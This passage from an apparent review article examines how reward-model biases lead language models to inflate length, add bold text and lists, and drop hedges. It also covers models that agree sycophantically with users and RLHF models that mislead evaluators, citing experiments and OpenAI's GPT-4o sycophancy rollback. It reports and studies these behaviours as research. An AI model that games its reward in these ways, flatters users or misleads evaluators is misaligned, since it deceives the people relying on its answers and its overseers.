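| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
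| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, picking the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward score. A stronger reward model might leave less for the penalty to correct.

Pessimistic selection would probably do little to correct a common stylistic preference. If the base policy already uses bullets in a fifth of its answers, bulleted answers are typical enough that the predictor will have learned to handle them, and the penalty would barely lower their scores. It would lower the scores of bizarre or extremely long answers more.

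## What PPO and DPO do to length and formatting

PPO and DPO change the model's parameters, so they can move its style much further than choosing among a few samples can. To measure this for length, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, once with the reward model from each of their three datasets, and compared 500 answers from before training with 500 from after.

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Change |
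|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | +130% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | +27% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | +59% |

WebGPT's raters picked the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet after PPO the answers were so much longer that their lengths barely overlapped with those of the old ones. RLCD's labels favored the longer answer more often, in 63.1% of comparisons, but its answers grew by less than half as much in percentage terms.

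Length limits affect two of these figures. Testing capped every answer at about 256 tokens, so the Stack policy was probably hitting the limit almost every time and might otherwise have written longer answers. On WebGPT, PPO training cut answers off at 156 tokens, but the trained policy's answers averaged 230 tokens in testing. The reward model never scored an answer that long during training, so the policy seems to have learned not to stop, rather than to produce a length that the reward favored.

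### Reward gains at equal length

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. They averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers, and divided the result by the total gain to get the share that did not come from length. This share would be 0% if PPO had only made answers longer and 100% if it had improved them without changing their length.

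| Dataset | Total reward gain | Share left at equal length | Share left with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few bins held many answers from both policies, so the researchers repeated the analysis on runs with three times the KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT average to 120 tokens. The 15% from that run is probably the better estimate, though the total gain there was only 0.20.

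Stack's higher share may partly reflect the length limit. Its answers started out long, so the policy had little room to earn reward by adding more text. The researchers also suggest that features other than length matter more for technical questions.

The bins show what the reward model rewarded, but not whether the extra text was useful. The paper prints some answers from before and after PPO, and the results are mixed. One question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The original model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent a long paragraph on the other options. Another question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it became a paragraph, which adds that some people may choose to stay in one position while asleep.

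### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length of }y}{L}-1\right|.$$

The score is highest when an answer has exactly *L* tokens and falls steadily on either side. *L* was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and the usual KL penalty still applied. A simpler comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model.

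AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated raters built on OpenAI models, compared each policy with the SFT model. The table gives the win rates, with the average output length in tokens in parentheses.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO rewarded for length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
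| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. According to these judges, a reward with no information about quality did as well as one trained on tens of thousands of preference labels.

A preference for long answers among the judges could explain the results on Stack, where all four methods gave answers of about 250 tokens and won about equally often, but not the results on the other two datasets. There, the longest of eight answers was longer than what length-rewarded PPO produced but did no better than an ordinary SFT answer, so PPO must have changed something besides length.

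The researchers guess that the KL penalty explains this result. The base policy rarely repeats itself, so padding by repetition would move the policy far from it and incur a large penalty. Writing a more descriptive answer would reach the target with a smaller penalty. The runs without a penalty fit this account, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer and won less often. But those answers may have lost because they were too long, and the researchers didn't test the two explanations against each other.

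On WebGPT, PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, while taking the longest of eight samples raised it only to 141. If lengths follow a bell curve, the longest-of-eight figure implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens among answers to the same prompt, so PPO's increase is about 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-*n* sampling would need well over 100,000 samples per prompt to match that, even with a reward model that scored only length. On RLCD, however, PPO lengthened answers less than taking the longest of eight did.

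These results all come from small models, short training runs and fairly weak reward models. The WebGPT reward model had apparently learned little apart from length, and a better one would let a policy earn more reward in ways other than making its outputs longer. The results are strongest as a warning about evaluation, because a simulated judge can prefer a policy to its SFT model even if the reward model has learned nothing about quality.

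### Policies trained on planted formatting bias

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for formatting, first with offline DPO, using the reward models in which they had planted a preference for bold text and lists. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. With all four reward models, the trained policy used more bold text and lists than before. One of the four had no planted pairs, so removing formatted examples from the reward model's training data didn't prevent the increase.

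That model already formatted heavily. For their main comparison, the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning only and almost never used bold text. They chose the reward model with both planted preferences, which gave the higher score to the bold version in 83% of test pairs and to the list version in 80%. They then trained policies in three ways, with the same number of queries to the reward model:

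- **Offline DPO.** The starting policy wrote all the answers in advance, for 60,000 prompts.
- **Iterative DPO.** Training went through the same prompts in three batches of 20,000. After each batch, the updated policy wrote the answers for the next one.
- **PPO.** The policy wrote fresh answers throughout training.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
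|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, PPO by about 79 and iterative DPO by about 99. For lists, the factors were only 2.2, 2.4 and 3.4. The claim that online training amplifies formatting more than offline training does is well supported for bold text. For lists, it holds for iterative DPO, but PPO's two-point lead over offline DPO could easily be chance.

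Ordinary preference data can evidently produce heavy formatting without planted pairs. For comparison, the paper lists two policies that other groups trained from the same starting model, using reward models with more preference data and no planted pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

Judged quality rose along with the formatting, so it is hard to call the whole change harmful. But GPT-4 is the judge in AlpacaEval, and when two answers differed only in bold text, it chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, the plain one in 1%, and rated the rest as ties. (The 89.5% given earlier counts each tie as half a win.) AlpacaEval's adjustment corrects for length but not for bold text, so some of the apparent improvement may be the formatting itself. On GSM8K, where formatting doesn't make a wrong answer correct,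 accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

### Why fresh answers matter

A reward model's preference for bold text can affect which answer wins only if at least one answer contains some. If the starting policy uses bold text in 0.37% of answers, at least one of five answers will contain it for about 1.8% of prompts, or roughly 1,100 out of 60,000. Offline DPO can learn about bold text only from those prompts.

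Iterative DPO starts in the same position, but each round of training supplies more examples of the style for the next round to reinforce, as happens continuously in PPO. According to Zhang and colleagues, the iterative DPO policy was about as biased after one batch of 20,000 prompts as offline DPO was after all 60,000. If that policy used bold text in 4.2% of answers, about 19% of the next batch, or 3,900 prompts, would each have at least one bold answer among its five answers.

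This also suggests why lists behaved differently. They appeared in 27% of the starting policy's answers, so about 79% of prompts would have had at least one answer with a list and one without among the five. Offline DPO already had many such pairs to learn from, and fresh answers added less.

A second difference between the methods has nothing to do with fresh answers. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed starting point, and Zhang and colleagues reset that point after each batch. If each round reached its exact optimum, the odds of a style with reward gap δ would grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ every time, so after *k* rounds

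$$\text{odds}_k=\text{odds}_0\times e^{k\delta/\beta}.$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.033. In the earlier example, with bullets in 20% of answers and δ = 0.2, one round raises the share to 65% and three rounds raise it to 99%. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the direction is the same. The PPO run also started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, but these weights are comparable only if both methods put rewards on the same scale.

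The experiment held the number of reward queries equal but not the optimization strength. It is good evidence that online methods, as people normally run them, pick up a formatting bias faster. It is still unclear how much of that comes from newly sampled answers and how much from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting policy. Running iterative DPO with the original reference policy throughout would help separate the two effects.

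### How DPO lengthens answers

DPO also lengthened outputs on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Each increase was smaller than with PPO.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) compared the growth in answer length with the length difference in the labels. The study trained Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human judgments. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only 5% to 8% longer, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.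 Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

A language model writes one token at a time and may stop after any of them. If it has a constant 2% chance of stopping after each token, its answers average 50 tokens. Reducing that chance to 1% doubles the average to 100. For the ideal policy to make that change at β = 0.1, the reward needs to rise by only β × ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.001, per extra token. An answer 70 tokens longer would then get 0.07 more reward, and raters would pick it over the shorter one 51.8% of the time.

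A preference that weak would be very hard to notice in a dataset, yet it is enough to double the length of the answers. At β = 0.05, the same bonus would exactly offset the chance of stopping, and answers would run until they hit a limit. Real models stop at the end of a thought rather than at random, so the effect should be smaller. But the example shows why the small difference between winners and losers poorly predicts how long the trained model's answers will be.

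Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward, which is the score that a trained policy assigns to an answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}.$$

On the labeled answers, this score had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained policy wrote, the correlation was 0.55 to 0.68, meaning length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in the score. The researchers conclude that DPO learns a rule that fits the labeled answers and then extrapolates it to much longer ones, where there are no labels to correct it.

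Part of that correlation is arithmetic, however, because the logarithm in the formula is a sum with one term per token. When a policy writes an answer, it tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the base policy does. The terms are therefore positive on average, and longer answers tend to have larger sums. This would happen with any policy that differs from its base, even one with no preference for length, so the doubling in length is stronger evidence than the correlation.

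Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran the same kind of regression on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger two. It also explained more when a tight KL constraint kept the policy near its base. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a *looser* constraint gives longer answers, because they measured length itself, not how much of the implicit reward it explains. A tightly constrained policy may change little, with length making up most of the change. A loosely constrained policy gives even longer answers but also learns other features. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint relies on the simplest features first.

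Preference labels can't rule out strange behavior under DPO, because its loss depends only on the ratio of the two labeled answers' probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the base policy treats the first two alike, and raters have split evenly between them. A policy that gives each of those two answers 50% fits the labels perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 5% and the unrated third answer the other 90%.

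In a toy version of this problem, the researchers trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. The probability of both sequences fell during training, while some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share. A language model has far more unlabeled answers that could gain probability, including longer ones. This result doesn't explain why long answers in particular would gain it. The cause has to be the labels, the way the model generalizes, or the training formula.

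Answers get longer early in training. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, at β = 0.1 on the dialogue data, they were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked then. Further training only increased the length and the distance from the base policy.

### When the algorithm adds length

Some researchers blame the DPO formula as well as the labels. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, argues that because DPO sums over tokens, a long answer contributes more terms than a short one and can dominate the comparison. If training shifted every token's log-probability by 0.01, the total would shift by 2 nats for a 200-token answer and by 1 for a 100-token answer. Lu and colleagues remove the imbalance by averaging the terms or by sampling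 the same number of tokens from both answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a similar explanation and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter after a correction.

A correction that dampens the influence of length also suppresses any preference for length in the labels, so getting shorter answers with it doesn't prove that DPO's formula caused the length. Summing the token log-probabilities is right in principle, because the sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO would favor long answers only if the raters did. If the formula adds length, it does so because real training falls short of that ideal.

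The case is clearer for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models. GRPO draws a group of *G* answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average, which saves training a separate network to estimate the expected reward. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, its objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\left(\frac{w_{i,1}+w_{i,2}+\cdots+w_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

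where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer *i*, $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $w_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token *t* in answer *i* divided by the old one.

Dividing by $|y_i|$, the answer's length in tokens, causes the problem. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so that each right answer has *A* = 1 and each wrong one has *A* = −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 400 tokens gets only 0.0025. This smaller penalty per token means wrong answers tend to get longer. Short right answers get a larger boost per token than long ones, so right answers tend to get shorter.

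Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on math problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so rater preferences could not affect it. Answers grew longer as accuracy improved, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, so learning to reason at length may not explain all of the growth. With a corrected version of the algorithm, length leveled off and wrong answers were much shorter. The correction removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

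*RL in Name Only?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the role of wrong answers. It compared two simpler training methods, one that used both right and wrong answers and one that used only right answers. The first produced longer outputs, as the explanation predicts.

Other measurements provide weaker evidence of the same effect. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to grade-school math problems had grown from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. The test used only 100 problems, and the average for wrong answers includes only those the model missed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. Problem difficulty alone could explain that pattern, since harder problems take more steps and models get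 them wrong more often.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters overall. The values of $A_i$ in a group always add up to zero, so the pressures toward longer wrong answers and shorter right ones start out balanced. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the net effect in GRPO to be minor for a similar reason. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a later relative of GRPO that uses the probability of the whole answer and discards many more tokens from each update. In GSPO, answers tend to get longer when accuracy is low and shorter when it is high.

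### Labels or algorithm?

Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked. Each divided by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't. Singhal and colleagues trained their policies with one of the five, TRL, and Zhang and colleagues mainly followed the recipe of another, OpenRLHF. Some of the growth in their experiments could therefore come from a software error.

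The software flaw, dividing by length, is unlikely to explain most of the increase in length. Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward model for harmlessness, which tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and the answers didn't get longer. On Stack, PPO with a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs made answers shorter. The flaw would have been present in those runs too, so the direction of the change must have depended on the reward. Dividing by length also offers no obvious explanation for bold text and lists.

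Length growth is still easy to produce in newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B for chat quality. Its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, rising throughout training without leveling off. Answers grew by about the same proportion in the WebGPT experiment three years earlier, but Qwen3-8B is a much more capable model and its answers started out ten times as long.

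The researchers attribute the doubling to a reward that favors length, and they have some evidence. When they rescaled the rewards to counter the advantage of long answers, the model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length of its answers rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO did no better overall, so its extra thousand tokens apparently helped little. If both runs used the same loss, the division by length alone can't account for the doubling, though it may have made a biased reward easier to exploit.

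## Confident wording and agreement with the user

Extra length and bold text mostly waste the reader's time. Confident wording can do more harm, because people use it to decide whether to check an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" 89% of the time and on hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" less than 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, which gave no sign of confidence either way, 86% of the time. People evidently treat a missing hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model that never hedges can mislead them even without emphatic wording.

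### Raters miss errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Paid raters then marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which paid raters found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
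|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The paid raters found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most, although the raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors.

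The researchers knew what they were testing, and their sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with about 57 authoritative answers and 48 cautious ones, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% could be due to chance. The gap between the paid raters and the researchers grew from 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for authoritative ones, an increase barely outside the margin of error.

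This is an experiment, so the hidden instruction caused the difference. But the instruction changed what the answers said as well as how they sounded. Models told to sound unsure refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction. The analysis left out refusals, but other differences in content remain, so the effect of tone alone is less certain.

Other raters scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and those scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since a well-informed answer may also sound more assertive. In the same paper, raters who saw an answer to the wrong question marked it as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Their overall opinion of an answer seems to have influenced their search for mistakes, so a good impression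 could hide errors.

### Raters penalize hedges

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in four preference datasets, including WebGPT, that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), though it should be less common there if raters liked certainty.

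In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also picked plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty.

These figures are correlational. People and models hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged answers may lose because they are worse. The three comparisons also don't fit on one Bradley-Terry scale. If emphatic answers lose to plain ones and hedged answers lose to emphatic ones by similar margins, hedged answers should lose to plain ones by about twice that margin. They don't, and differences in quality could explain why.

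Optimization could amplify even a preference this weak. If "9% less often" means a win rate of 45.5% against 54.5%, and the answers were equally good, the reward gap δ for hedging would be about −0.18. At β = 0.1, an ideal policy that started with hedges in 20% of its answers would end up with them in 4%.

### Reward models penalize hedges on right and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues then tested the OpenAssistant reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", but no answer. Plain openings averaged a score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

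The order matches the labels, but the differences are far larger. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean raters pick the plain one more than 99% of the time. This gap shouldn't be read as the model's δ for hedging, because an opening with no answer is unlike anything raters compared, and reward scores are unreliable on unusual text.

Fein and colleagues tested complete answers. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They measured how often five reward models scored the right answer above a wrong one. When only the right answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). The hedge was the only change, so it must have caused the drop, although the test covers just one way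 of expressing doubt.

Accuracy dropped least for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. This isn't a sign of fairness, because the model's accuracy was only about 50% to begin with and had little room to fall. The top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark lost 27 points. On grade-school math questions, it chose the hedged right answer over a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

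Preferring the direct version of a right answer is reasonable, since hedging it only adds doubt. Reward models should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer, but they usually didn't. When both versions were wrong, the RewardBench 2 leader preferred the hedged one in 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the benchmark. But on one benchmark, one model preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

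A simple calculation shows what this does to a policy's incentives. Suppose a hedge costs *a* points of reward when the answer is right and earns *b* points when it is wrong. A policy that has probability *p* of being right gains from hedging only if

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, the policy should hedge whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if a hedge also loses reward on wrong answers, *b* is negative and hedging never pays, however unsure the policy is. By this measure, most of the reward models would teach a policy to stop hedging altogether. (Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty by editing the models' internal representations.)

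Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias toward higher numerical confidence ratings. They took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to otherwise identical copies. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher number, even when people had rejected the answer. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence rating.

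ArmoRM, one of the models tested, also picked the preferred answers in most of the Skywork preference collection. Its bias could therefore have entered the training data of later reward models, though few ordinary answers end with a confidence score.

### What training does to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. They asked a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 7B model trained with DPO to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Both models' ratings varied widely before training and were mostly high afterward. This pattern appeared across six sets of questions.

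This kind of comparison shows that confidence rose during training but not why. To test whether the reward model was responsible, the researchers trained their own policies from the supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The first run used ordinary PPO, with no request for a confidence rating in the prompts. The second run added that request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts so that the reward model could score the ratings directly. The third run used the same prompts as the second, but with a reward model that the researchers had retrained to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

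They report each policy's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average stated confidence. The table shows that estimate for answers given without step-by-step reasoning.

| Policy | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional exams |
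|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| Ordinary PPO | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| PPO with confidence requests | Nearly 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| The same, with the retrained reward model | 89% | 87% | 89% |

Ordinary PPO barely changed stated confidence in these runs. Once the reward model could score the confidence ratings, the policy gave near-certain ratings almost every time, although it answered only 77% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 44% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Its ratings also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Since the last two rows differ only in the reward model, they are good causal evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence transfers to the policy.

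The paper says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its results for Llama 3 8B mostly show the opposite. Across six sets of questions, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, calibration error fell in nine of twelve cases. The policy had become more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. On math problems with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while the implied average confidence stayed at 98% or higher. Calibration error alone is therefore a poor test of whether training made a model sound more confident.

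In ordinary answers, confidence usually shows in the wording. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine publicly available language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When not asked to express confidence, the models did so in only 5% of answers. When asked, they used emphatic wording in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%, and 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

This helps explain how models can sound emphatic even though raters don't reward emphasis. A model mostly uses plain statements when it can, but when it has to express some level of confidence, it uses either an emphatic phrase or a hedge, and reward models penalize the hedge more.

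Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while earlier versions did the reverse. This evidence is correlational because the versions may differ in other ways. For Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues compared the base model with one trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that Llama 2 also sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, but the two have different base models and training data, so this is even weaker evidence about RLHF.

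None of these studies follows the bias all the way from labels to policy. To do that, researchers would have to train reward models on labels that differ only in how raters treated hedges, then optimize a policy against each reward model. The experiments show that reward models penalize hedges and that policies learn to produce what reward models score highly. The reward models plausibly learned the penalty from raters, but the studies have not proven it.

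### Agreement with the user

Sycophantic answers, like overconfident ones, can please a rater without being right. Unlike length or bold text, agreement depends on the prompt, because the same answer can agree with one user and contradict another. A reward model therefore has to compare the answer with the prompt to reward agreement.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) provides the evidence from labels. As Shapira and colleagues summarize it, an answer that fits the user's beliefs is more likely to win a comparison, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This correlation depends on how well the analysis measured those qualities. If raters and the analysis both miss the same subtle error, agreement can appear to have an effect of its own.

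Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeable answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeable answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. The researchers conjecture this but don't test it. If they are right, having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers would reduce sycophancy, even with the same rating instructions.

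To test whether reward models favor agreement, they used factual questions to which the user had added a mistaken guess or an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts, and this share was similar for the larger and smaller reward models.

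The sign of that gap predicted whether best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more or less common, as the covariance theorem implies. The researchers measured the gap on answers from models other than the one they sampled from, so the prediction wasn't circular.

On most prompts, however, corrections scored higher, so optimization should often reduce sycophancy. Yet a publicly available PPO version of the same starting model was more sycophantic overall than the original. The PPO model's training may have used a different reward model, and a few prompts with large score differences can outweigh many with small ones. The overall effect depends on which prompts people send, which the 30% to 40% figure doesn't measure.

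The instructions may also have affected the style of the answers. In the paper's example, the agreeing answer opens with "Yes, you're basically right", while the correction opens with "Actually, the correct answer is No." Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might prefer the warmer or more assertive answer for its style, and that they didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also have no correct answer, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

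Fein and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing the user's message instead of the answers. They used only questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, with the RewardBench 2 leader at 31%. Since the suggestion was the only change, it must have caused the reversals. The OpenAssistant model had the 63% rate, but it may have gotten many of the original questions right by luck, without a firm preference for the right answer.

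Correct suggestions helped, but not every time. When the user suggested the right answer, the reward models chose it in 60% to 99.6% of cases. The model that scored 99.6% also followed wrong suggestions 58% of the time, so its high score partly reflects a tendency to agree with the user.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

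This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the people who give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also wrote the prompts. But OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. Its account is an informed judgment about a likely cause, and it doesn't measure how strongly the ratings favored agreement.

### Approval without correctness

The larger worry is that training on human judgments could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge the answers a model gave, before and after RLHF, to questions about long passages and to programming problems. They gave the evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes and compared their verdicts with the known correct answers.

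After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers as right, the most worrying kind of mistake, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The evaluators worked under time limits both before and after RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limits contributed to the problem.

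Reviewers who later examined the study's code dispute this result. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they argue that serious bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general point that optimizing for human approval can reward misleading answers. Until someone repeats the full study with the bugs fixed, its percentages are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

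## Attempts to remove the bias

Researchers have tried to remove stylistic biases from the preference data, the reward model's scores and the training objective. Each approach requires someone to name the stylistic feature and decide how much of its effect on the labels reflects bias rather than quality.

### Changing the preference data

The simplest fix is to delete training pairs that contain the feature. When Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, formatting still increased after DPO. They also report that filtering discards a substantial part of the data and weakens the reward model.

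Training data that counters some biases can make others worse. The reward model OffsetBias is an existing model, FsfairX, trained further on data that targets several biases, but not formatting. On Zhang and colleagues' pairs, which differed in a single feature, the model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% after this training, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

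Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs instead of deleting them. They took pairs in which neither answer had the stylistic feature they were targeting and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The original winner remained the preferred answer in the new pair. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, reduced how often reward models contradicted the human majority, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed.

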